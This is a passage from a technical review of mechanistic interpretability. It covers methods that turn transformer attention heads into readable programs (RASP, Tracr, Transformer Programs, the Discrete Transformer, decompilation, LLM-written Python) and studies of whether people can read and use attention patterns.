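If a rule specifies exactly where a head attends, a computer can follow the rule in the head's place, and anyone can check whether the model still works. Li and colleagues built such rules into new models, but people had to find and write each one. More recent methods get the rules from training or have a language model write them as code. Some of these methods also specify what information a head moves, which Li and colleagues' rules did not.

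### A programming language for attention

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Two operations describe an attention head. *Select* compares a query at each position with a key at every position and marks the pairs that pass a yes-or-no test, which is a predicate in Li and colleagues' sense. *Aggregate* averages a chosen value over the marked positions. This program reverses a text:

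```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

In "hey", the positions are 0, 1 and 2 and the length is 3. Position 0 therefore attends to position 2 and copies its "y". The full output is "yeh".

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. Researchers know the program behind the weights, so they can use these models to check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compiled programs from their own symbolic language into transformers that they describe as completely interpretable. But a person has to know the algorithm before writing the program, and nobody knows one for producing ordinary English.

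### Training a transformer that converts to Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) used training to produce the programs. They constrained a transformer so that whatever it learns converts directly into Python code, and called the results Transformer Programs.

In an ordinary transformer, all heads add their outputs to the same set of numbers in the residual stream. In a Transformer Program, each head writes to its own slot, so the stream becomes a list of named variables. The list starts with the token and its position, and every head adds one more variable. Each head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and copies the value unchanged. An attention pattern normally leaves out the value path, but here the name of the value variable is enough to describe it.

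The attention pattern comes from a learned table P, which lists, for each possible value of the query variable, the value to look for in the key variable. If q_i is the query variable at token i and k_j is the key variable at token j, the score is

$$S_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(q_i)=k_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The head then attends only to one token with a score of 1, and researchers call this hard attention. If several tokens match, the head picks the nearest. If none match, it attends to the first token, so these heads have an attention sink by design. Some heads count the matching tokens instead of copying from one. The feed-forward units are lookup tables that read two variables and write a new one.

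Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices directly, so during training the model mixes the options. Apart from some random noise, an option with score z gets a share proportional to $e^{z/\tau}$, where τ is a temperature that falls as training proceeds. Two options with scores of 2 and 1 get shares of 0.58 and 0.42 at the initial temperature of 3. At the final temperature of 0.01, the higher-scoring option's share is almost 1. After training, Friedman and colleagues make each choice final and print the model as code.

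Their simplest program has two layers with one head each. It reads letters and numbers in turn, and after a repeated letter it must output the number that followed that letter before. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The program works like an induction head:

- The first head uses positions as both query and key. Its table sends position 2 to position 1, position 3 to position 2, and so on, and it copies the token it finds there. The position of "1" now has a variable that says "a".
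- The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's variable as its key. At the last "a", it looks for a position where that variable says "a". It finds the position of "1" and copies the token.

The learned table contains an error: position 9 looks back to position 0 instead of position 8. This doesn't disturb the lookup because position 9 is the last of the ten positions, which are numbered from 0, so no later token looks up what it recorded. The program answered every test example correctly. A reader can see from the code why the error is harmless, which would be much harder to establish from an ordinary head's weights.

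### How well the learned programs work

Friedman and colleagues tested seven tasks from the RASP paper on sequences of at most 8 symbols, or 16 for the bracket tasks, and reported the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, later trained their own versions and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was correct. The table gives the best program found for each task. The line counts are for Friedman and colleagues' programs after unnecessary code was automatically removed.

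| Task | Tokens correct, Friedman and colleagues | Lines of code | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100.0% | 160 | 100.00% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 635 | 100.00% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 713 | 99.79% |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.30% | 892 | 98.60% |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.09% | 733 | 95.75% |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 423 | 97.45% |
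| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 666 | 16.45% |

The two scoring methods mostly give similar results, except on ranking, where Lee and colleagues' program got 82.89 percent of tokens right but fewer than one in six answers.

Longer inputs are a bigger problem. When Friedman and colleagues raised both the maximum length and the number of different symbols to 16, accuracy in the hardest case fell more than 50 points below that of a standard transformer. The reversal task suggests that training is the obstacle. A two-layer program with one head per layer can reverse sequences of any length, but training from random starting values produced programs that got only 23 to 24 percent of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention choices by hand and trained the rest, including the lookup table, all three runs reached between 94 and 96 percent, so the difficulty was in finding the attention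 patterns.

They also tested programs on ordinary text, where the task was to recognise names of people, places and organisations in news reports. The best program scored 76.1 F1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer of similar size and 66.2 for always choosing a word's most common label. Its lead over the most-common-label baseline shows that the program uses context. For example, one head copies a variable from the previous word, and the label "location" becomes more likely if that variable has the value "V03". This value covers "at" and "In", but also "Saturday" and "match", so a person still has to interpret the groups formed in training.

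The sentence classification results are less informative. On sentiment, subjectivity and news topics, the programs beat a simple model that ignores word order by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, so those tasks barely need attention. Sorting questions by type is a better test, on which the program reached 85.6 percent, compared with 74.8 for the simple model and 88.6 for a standard transformer.

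### Whether the programs are readable

Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines. At early positions, one of its heads checks the sequence for a 1, and at most later positions it checks for a 4. If the digit is present, it becomes a more likely output at those positions. Each line is easy to follow, but this part of the program is a set of hints about where digits tend to end up, which is not how a person would write a program to sort a list.

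Lee and colleagues used such code to explain a model's error. Their counting program was correct on every test example, but a formal search for counterexamples found that it failed on a sequence of seven 4s, where it output 6 at each position instead of 7. The code showed that the attention head had counted correctly, but 7 was missing from the list of possible answers because no training example had required it. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs. This establishes that the models are always right on this one small task, which no attention study of a language model has come close to doing.

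Reading the code helps only up to a point with Lee and colleagues' frequency-ranking programs, which have more than 2,000 lines and 96 components each. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but one program answered 4, 4, 1. At the second place, a head following a clear rule correctly counted the four 4s. Before the program used this count, "3" led "4" by 15.894 to 15.797. The final layer, which still has ordinary numerical weights, then subtracted 8.584 from the score of "3" and only 1.445 from that of "4". The error therefore came from how the model used the count. The researchers could explain individual mistakes like this one but could not recover the program's overall method.

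Making the choices final can also destroy what the model has learned. One of Lee and colleagues' addition models got 90.50 percent of answers right while it was still mixing options. The program extracted from it at that point got every digit right in only 14.16 percent of answers. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, five models each exceeded 99.89 percent accuracy during training, but four became less accurate as the temperature fell.

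In 2025, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son proposed a successor, Adaptive Transformer Programs, that makes this transition more gradual. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weights to Code* that the shares start out as those of a softmax and gradually become those of a sparsemax, which can set the weaker options to exactly zero. Lee and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method, which got an average of 65 percent of tokens correct on frequency ranking, compared with 82 percent for the original. This is weak evidence against the method, because they tested only one task and used their own code.

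### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues use the same gradual transition in their Discrete Transformer, lowering the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training. The model's residual stream is a list of plain numbers instead of categories. By the end of training, each head and feed-forward unit has settled on fixed inputs. A head copies one number from one position unchanged, and small feed-forward units do the arithmetic, each with two numbers as input.

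The head's queries and keys are still learned vectors, so the researchers can't read its rule directly from the weights as Friedman and colleagues can. They test two hypotheses against its attention tables instead:

- *Fixed offset*: the head always attends to the token a certain number of places back.
- *Windowed extreme*: the head attends to the largest, or smallest, of the last few numbers.

In the sequence 3, 7, 5, 2, for example, a head with an offset of one attends from the 2 to the 5. A head that selects the largest of the last three numbers attends to the 7. A head passes the test for a fixed offset if enough of its attention falls at a single distance. It passes the test for selecting a maximum or minimum if it picks the correct number often enough. A search program looks for a short formula that reproduces the outputs of the feed-forward units. The researchers then combine the rules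 and formulas into Python code.

All the tasks are algorithmic or taken from simple physics, and none involves language. Zhang and colleagues also left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express.

| Type of task | Examples | Result of the extracted programs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | Sum of the last two numbers, motion of a spring | 6 of 8 fully correct |
| Non-linear rules | Larger of the last two numbers, remainder after division by 3 | 14 of 16 fully correct |
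| Continuous quantities | Moving average, height in free fall | 5 tasks, average error below 0.01 |

Of the four programs that were not fully correct, two scored 98 and 99 percent, and the other two scored 67 and 2 percent. An earlier method for recurrent networks solved 21 of the 24 tasks in the first two rows, one more than the Discrete Transformer, but could not handle continuous quantities.

Some heads matched neither hypothesis. Li and colleagues also couldn't interpret some of the most important heads in BERT. In the Discrete Transformer, a researcher can trace which later components use a head's output. In one program, no component used the unmatched head's output, so its disordered attention made no difference. But the two hypotheses fit these tasks better than they would fit language. When Zhang and colleagues added a task that requires looking up a value by its key, they needed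 another hypothesis, that a head attends to a matching key, which is close to the same-word rule.

They also showed that the task alone doesn't determine the attention pattern. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the model normally copies the previous number with a fixed-offset head and compares the two in a feed-forward unit. When they trained the model without feed-forward units, it learned a head that attended directly to the larger number. Both models answer correctly and have equally readable attention patterns, but a reader can infer the task only from the second model's pattern.

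### Programs from ordinary small transformers

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer need special training. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead extract programs from small GPT-2-style models trained in the usual way. They first rewrite the whole model, including its values and feed-forward layers, in a version of RASP. This program has a line for each path that information can take, so for a model with four layers of four heads it has 16,201,616 lines. They then remove every part that the model doesn't need and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "key equals query". They accept a program if it gives the same answer as the model on at least 90 percent of inputs.

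The 16-million-line program came from a model that finds the most frequent character in a string, and it shrank to three lines. These lines average the tokens with equal weights and output the one with the largest share. The head's uniform attention pattern alone reveals nothing about the task. The program explains the model because it also specifies what the head averages and how the model uses the result. A model that copies strings without repeated symbols yielded an induction program much like the one Friedman and colleagues had found, although nothing in its training favoured readable rules.

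Huang and colleagues could extract programs only from models that handled inputs longer than those they had trained on. On algorithmic tasks, they succeeded for all eight tasks where a model generalised in this way and for none of the three where no model did. On formal languages, such as sequences of matched brackets, they succeeded with 9 of the 14 models that generalised and none of the three that didn't. A model without a general method may have no short program to find, so readability may depend partly on whether the model has learned a simple method, which researchers can't add afterwards. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as such a simple program, but suggest that parts of one could.

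### Python for the heads of language models

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) apply the idea to pretrained language models by describing only the attention patterns. They recorded the attention tables of every head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 3B on simple short stories. For each head, they gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 some texts and the strongest 2.5 percent of the attention weights, and it wrote a Python function that takes a text and returns a complete attention table. The function could use standard grammar-analysis tools. They then showed Claude where its best attempt fitted well and badly, and it revised that attempt once.

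Claude wrote nearly 4,000 candidate functions for about $150. Hayes and colleagues kept 1,664 of them, one for each head in the four models. Li and colleagues had only a handful of rules, which people found by looking at a few articles.

To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compare its table Â with the head's real table A:

$$\text{overlap}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

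Suppose a head in a text-generating model has these weights for three tokens, and the program always attends to the first token:

| Token | Head's weights | Program's weights | Sum of minima | Sum of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The overlap is 2.7 divided by 3.3, or 82 percent. The program puts 90 percent of the attention in the right place, but the overlap is lower because misplaced attention both lowers the sum of the minima and raises the sum of the maxima. In general, if a program puts a share s of the attention in the right place, the overlap is s/(2 − s).

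With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama. An overlap of 79 percent means that about 88 percent of a head's attention is where the program puts it. BERT's heads were harder to describe, perhaps because they can attend in both directions. Hayes and colleagues mention overlaps of up to 99 percent, but only for the best-fitting heads.

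An average can also mislead in the other direction, because a substantial fraction of heads had overlaps below 40 percent. If a fifth of a model's heads scored 30 percent, the rest would have to average 91 percent to bring the mean to 79. The median would then be well above the mean, and a reader couldn't tell from either number that no program describes a fifth of the heads.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models are easier to describe because they have narrower functions. Attention sinks offer a simpler explanation. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks made up a growing share of heads as Llama models got larger, and "attend to the first token" is about the easiest program to write. Three models from different families are also weak evidence for a claim about size. An appendix to the paper by Hayes and colleagues describes Llama's overlaps as generally moderate and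 GPT-2's as higher, which is hard to reconcile with the averages.

### The best program often came from another head

For many heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Some improvement is automatic, since a head's best program in the whole library can't score lower than the one written for it. But if Claude had captured what was distinctive about each head, programs written for other heads should rarely score higher. Claude probably did worse because it saw only the strongest weights, while the overlap counts all of them.

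The result suggests that a small number of general programs describe most heads. In Llama, a few types of program dominate nearly all layers. This makes the library easier to read, but one description then covers heads that behave differently. Hayes and colleagues note that many heads in the same group attend mostly to the first token and occasionally do something else.

A program gains little overlap score by describing those occasions. If a head attends to the first token from 49 tokens of a 50-token text and has a useful effect only at the remaining one, a program that always attends to the first token scores 49/51, or 96 percent, but misses everything useful that the head does. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the start token unless the previous token is an apostrophe, so a program that always attends to the start token would also get a high score for it.

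### Running the model with programs in place of heads

The replacement test is a better check because it measures whether the model can do without a head's own attention weights. Hayes and colleagues replace the head's table with the program's and let the rest of the model run as before, starting with the heads whose programs fit best. Replacing 25 percent of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent on the same kind of stories that Claude had seen. On six multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning, they could replace 30 to 40 percent of the heads without a significant drop in scores.

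The higher figure doesn't mean that the programs capture 30 to 40 percent of what the heads do, although Hayes and colleagues come close to saying so. Multiple-choice scores can hold up while perplexity rises sharply, as they did in Sok and colleagues' pruning experiment. The 16 percent increase in perplexity here is not small, and it is larger than the increase Kerce and Fox reported for models with independent attention heads.

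The order of replacement also matters, because the best-fitting heads are replaced first and these are largely attention sinks, which a model can nearly do without. Some models did slightly better on the multiple-choice tests after the first replacements. Hayes and colleagues suspect that this resembles the effect of pruning, where removing a head can help. They also found that the better a program fits a head, the less perplexity rises when it replaces that head, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in absolute value. Sinks could produce much of this correlation, since they are easy to describe and mostly harmless to replace.

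It still matters where a sink head attends. When Hayes and colleagues replaced only 5 percent of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional pattern instead of the programs, the model's perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent. A likely reason is that sink heads then added the values of ordinary words to the residual stream, giving later layers inputs they had not been trained on. The test therefore shows that the programs put attention in roughly the right places, although for many heads that is just the first token.

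Li, Tai and colleagues fixed the attention patterns of a quarter of a small model's heads, without further training, and perplexity rose by 8 percent. This number isn't directly comparable with the 16 percent, because the models, texts and choice of heads differed. But because the fixed patterns ignored the words completely, successfully replacing a quarter of the heads is not enough to show that programs have captured how attention responds to language. Researchers would get better evidence by testing the heads with syntactic or other word-dependent programs separately, and comparing each program with the head's average pattern.

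### What a successful replacement proves

If a model works equally well when a program replaces a head's attention weights, it doesn't need that head's queries and keys on the texts tested. This is stronger evidence for a rule than an attention table that looks like one, because the rule has to work inside the model. It also shows that the pattern can be computed from the text alone, although the original head computed it from the residual stream.

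A match between a program and an attention head doesn't show that they use the same method. The program may call a grammar parser to find the verb, while the head may rely on word order or a feature from an earlier layer. The two can match on simple stories but differ on legal contracts. Rudin made the same objection to the model that ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores.

The program also doesn't describe the head's values, which still come from the neural network. Those values would be just as hard to read if programs replaced the attention weights of every head. Friedman and colleagues could write the value into the program because each of their heads copies a named variable with at most a few dozen possible settings, but heads in GPT-2 and Llama have no such variable.

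## Whether people can read and use attention patterns

A computer can check whether a program reproduces a head's attention table, but showing that a pattern is human-readable requires tests with people. "Human-readable" could mean that different readers find the same pattern in a head, that a reader can predict where the head will attend in a new text, or that knowing the pattern helps someone do a task. Researchers have hardly measured agreement between readers. They have tested predictions based on written rules, but apparently not predictions made by human readers. Most experiments on usefulness study a model's end users, who see highlighted words in one document and make one decision.

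Results about end users don't show whether researchers can read attention, because a researcher who inspects heads wants a rule that holds across many texts. Highlights often average many heads, which could hide a head that follows a rule perfectly. Users might also like the highlights from a model in which no head follows a rule.

### Whether readers agree

The shapes in attention tables seem fairly easy to recognise. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's tables into five classes, and *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reports seeing the same five. But the second team already knew the list, so this is weaker evidence than two independent sortings would be. Kovaleva and colleagues also trained an image classifier, which shows that a network can learn their labels but not that a second person would choose the same ones.

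Interpreting a shape is harder. Before taking measurements, Kovaleva and colleagues suspected that the vertical stripes reflected linguistically important words such as nouns or negations, but the stripes come from BERT's special markers. *Telling BERT's full story* later estimated how much each input word contributed to a head's output. By this measure, heads with stripes or diagonals behaved much like heads with no clear shape, and only the block pattern remained visible, in the first four layers.

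Labels for what a head does are less stable than labels for the shape of its attention pattern. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) revisited the labels that Wang and colleagues gave to heads in GPT-2 small in 2023. All three previous-token heads, which follow the simplest rule, kept their label, as did two of the three heads that attend to repeated words, but only two of the four induction heads did. However, the new labels relied on ranking heads by a score, so this is a comparison of two labeling procedures, not of two people's readings.

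*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) comes closest to a test with human readers, although its readers saw no attention tables. Elhelo and Geva used each head's value and output matrices to list 30 tokens that the head affects strongly, along with the five tokens the head promotes most in response to each. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". GPT-4o described the pattern in each list, and five graduate students judged its descriptions for 272 heads in two models.

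In 80 percent of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87 percent of its errors, it described a pattern that the student could not see. When the student did see a pattern, GPT-4o nearly always described it, and fewer than 2 percent of those descriptions were poor. But the students could see GPT-4o's description while they looked for a pattern, which may have influenced what they saw. The study also did not compare the students' judgments with each other.

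### Predicting what a head will do

Previous-token heads should be easy to predict. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) measured them in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten stories of about 1,000 words each. They behaved very consistently across the stories, so a reader who learned how they behave on one story could probably predict what they do on the next.

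More complicated rules need a stricter test. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) used a program to find rules for when a feature in a head's output is active, and scored them on texts not used to find them. For each feature, the researchers took the 100 texts where it was most active and 100 where it was completely inactive, and kept half of these for testing. The design is sensible, but it leaves out texts where the feature is weakly active, which are probably the hardest to predict.

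A familiar rule can also be too simple. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. Causal scrubbing replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other texts, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. The usual account explained only 35 percent of the loss. A more general version explained 89 percent, though the researchers don't consider it fully specific or fully understandable to people. This suggests that someone who had learned the usual account would miss much of what these heads do.

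Hayes and colleagues ran a similar test on machine-written programs for heads, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with people. It would be inexpensive. Several readers could separately study the same heads, write down a rule for each, and then mark where they expect the head to attend in new texts. Their marks would show how closely they agree with each other and how well they predict the head's attention weights.

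### Comparing attention with the words people choose

For end users, researchers more often ask whether a model's attention falls on the words a person would pick. For example, people explain the contradiction between "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing" by marking "five" and "ten".

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared such marks with the attention weights of three language models. They used 300 test examples each for inference and fact-checking, and 100 medical biographies. In each example, they selected the words with the most attention, taking as many as people had marked. The table gives the F1 scores after the models were trained on each task. The last row uses gradients multiplied by the input vectors instead of attention.

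| How the words were chosen | Inference | Fact-checking | Medical biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Attention, Llama 3 8B | 28.6 | 34.8 | 29.6 |
| Attention, Llama 2 7B | 32.9 | 32.9 | 32.3 |
| Attention, Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Gradients, Llama 3 8B | 49.2 | 36.3 | 46.7 |

On two of the three tasks, Llama 3's attention matches the words people choose as important only slightly better than random words do. Its gradients match people's choices much better on inference and biographies, so the model's output depends on those words even though its attention weights hardly show it. Mistral's attention matches people's choices better than Llama 3's, so the result depends a good deal on the model.

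Attention may match human annotations less well in more capable models. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* reports that adding recurrent layers to a classifier improved its performance but weakened this match. Training attention directly on the annotations improved the match but sometimes reduced performance.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) keeps the model unchanged and trains a second network to turn the model's attention patterns into the word choices people would make. The paper argues that agreement with people is a more principled standard than faithfulness tests, which have known flaws. Those tests are flawed, but a network trained to match people's choices could easily produce the plausible but unfaithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

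With eye tracking, researchers don't have to ask people to explain themselves. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared the four words that received the most attention in a sentiment task with the four that readers looked at most. About half matched in one dataset and about 40 percent in another, both better than chance. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of 23 people for *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*. They found that recurrent and convolutional models answered questions better when their attention was more like people's. XLNet, a transformer, performed best but did not show this pattern.

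Researchers care more about whether a human-like pattern identifies a head that the model needs. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". In an earlier study, people solved the same puzzles with icons instead of words while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements.

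Every model had what Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads, which attend to the symbol that appears only once. Changes in these heads' attention from puzzle to puzzle correlated with changes in people's gaze, at 0.37 on average. Yet the models' accuracy depended little on them. When the researchers removed 800 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B, starting with the most novelty-like, accuracy fell from 71.5 to 63.5 percent. Removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50 percent, and removing 125 heads chosen for their measured effect on the answer brought it below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

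Most of the match with human gaze came from puzzles in which the symbol that appears once is also the answer, so it isn't clear whether people and heads attended to it because it was novel or because it was the answer. The heads with the largest effect attended to the same symbol in those puzzles, so a researcher looking at attention alone could not have identified them. Pinier and colleagues also acknowledge that other heads may have compensated for the missing novelty heads.

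### Whether highlights help people decide

People seldom judge attention maps directly, according to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025). In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to do so. Each expert sorted 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial, using a tool that showed an XLNet model's predictions. The tool also showed highlights based on the attention weights in the model's last layer, averaged over all heads. The model was very accurate, with an average F1 of 0.97.

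The tool showed the weights as background shading, as text brightness or as a bar under each word, and a control condition had no highlights. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words had been, from 1 to 5. In the comparisons the researchers report, average ratings varied with the type of article, from 2.09 to 2.58 for shading, 2.03 to 2.34 for brightness and 1.57 to 1.75 for bars. The experts rated the model's probability for its prediction above 4 on average, whatever the display.

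Carvallo and colleagues conclude that the experts did not find attention weights particularly helpful, and that the way the weights were displayed affected the experts' opinions. The researchers had expected bars to do well because people compare lengths more accurately than shades, but the experts preferred the less precise formats. A study that used only bars would therefore have made attention look less helpful than one that used shading. Still, none of these average ratings reached the middle of the scale.

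The experts also rated their workload on a questionnaire. Mental demand averaged 37.2 with shading and 46.1 without highlights, but the experts felt more successful (61.6 against 55.3) and slightly less frustrated without highlights. With five people and standard deviations mostly between 15 and 30, these differences could easily be due to chance. The study measured opinions and workload, so it doesn't show whether highlights made the experts faster or more accurate.

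*HoT* (2025) measured speed and accuracy with highlights that don't come from attention. Instead, a language model marks the facts it uses in a question and again in its answer. With highlights, people took 47 seconds to check answers to arithmetic and reading problems, 15 seconds less than without. They accepted 84 percent of the correct answers but caught only 55 percent of the wrong ones, and highlights tended to make them believe an answer was right. *HoT* still estimates a net benefit on real datasets, presumably because most answers there are correct. It also cites a 2019 experiment by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights saved time and effort in classification, but poor ones made people less accurate.

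In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of a fake-review detector, participants strongly preferred written explanations to highlighted words. They said the detail and coherence of the written explanations made them trust the system more, but an explanation can be detailed and coherent without being faithful.

These experiments provide little evidence for or against Li and colleagues' proposal. Even if one head in XLNet's last layer had linked repeated words perfectly, averaging would have hidden it from the medical experts, and knowing about it might not have helped them recognise a randomised trial.

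### Tools for inspecting heads, and the danger of a few examples

Researchers have better displays than a shaded abstract, including T3-Vis, which Li and colleagues used. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes others, such as AttentionViz, which gives an overview of patterns across all layers and heads, and Attention Flows, which compares attention before and after fine-tuning. The paper's own tool teaches beginners how GPT-2 works, and in a study with 90 participants it improved understanding more than a blog post or video did. This is good evidence that interactive displays can teach people what attention is, but the participants did not have to work out what a particular head does.

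Anthropic's HeadVis, presented in its Transformer Circuits Thread, also shows which features contribute to an attention score and to the head's output. Users typically pick a head with an extreme value on some measure, look through its attention on example texts, and then check these features to find out why the head attends where it does. Checking the features matters because the first two steps favour heads and texts that look regular.

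A few examples can make a head look more regular than it is. If a head follows a rule in 70 percent of texts, the chance that five random texts all fit the rule is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Someone who inspected 36 such heads would expect about six to look perfectly regular. Li and colleagues began with five examples but avoided this mistake by checking each rule on a whole validation set.

Testing a head on more texts of the same kind doesn't always reveal what it does. One head in GPT-2 small appears, from its weights, to copy names. When Elhelo and Geva gave the model "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head strongly promoted that name in only 23 percent of cases. When the prompt paired each name with itself, as in "John->John", the head did so in 92 percent. A researcher could try hundreds of names in the first prompt and still conclude that the head rarely copies them.

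*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) also reports that many heads in GPT-2 small have more than one function. Using HeadVis, Anthropic's researchers found at least one other function in a head that they already knew counted characters to track line width. A rule that is correct for one set of examples may therefore describe only part of what a head does.

Katzy and colleagues relied less on chosen examples by grouping each head's patterns automatically, using about 110,000 tables per head. The patterns of most heads in the smallest StarCoder2 model fell into only a few groups, but those of some heads in the larger models formed many. The researchers also fed the models random tokens, a useful control that few studies of attention include. Most recognisable structure disappeared, including square shapes that they had not seen described before. This suggests that the square shapes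 depend on real code. Even with random tokens, though, one head produced a table that closely resembled the diagonals they had associated with induction heads.
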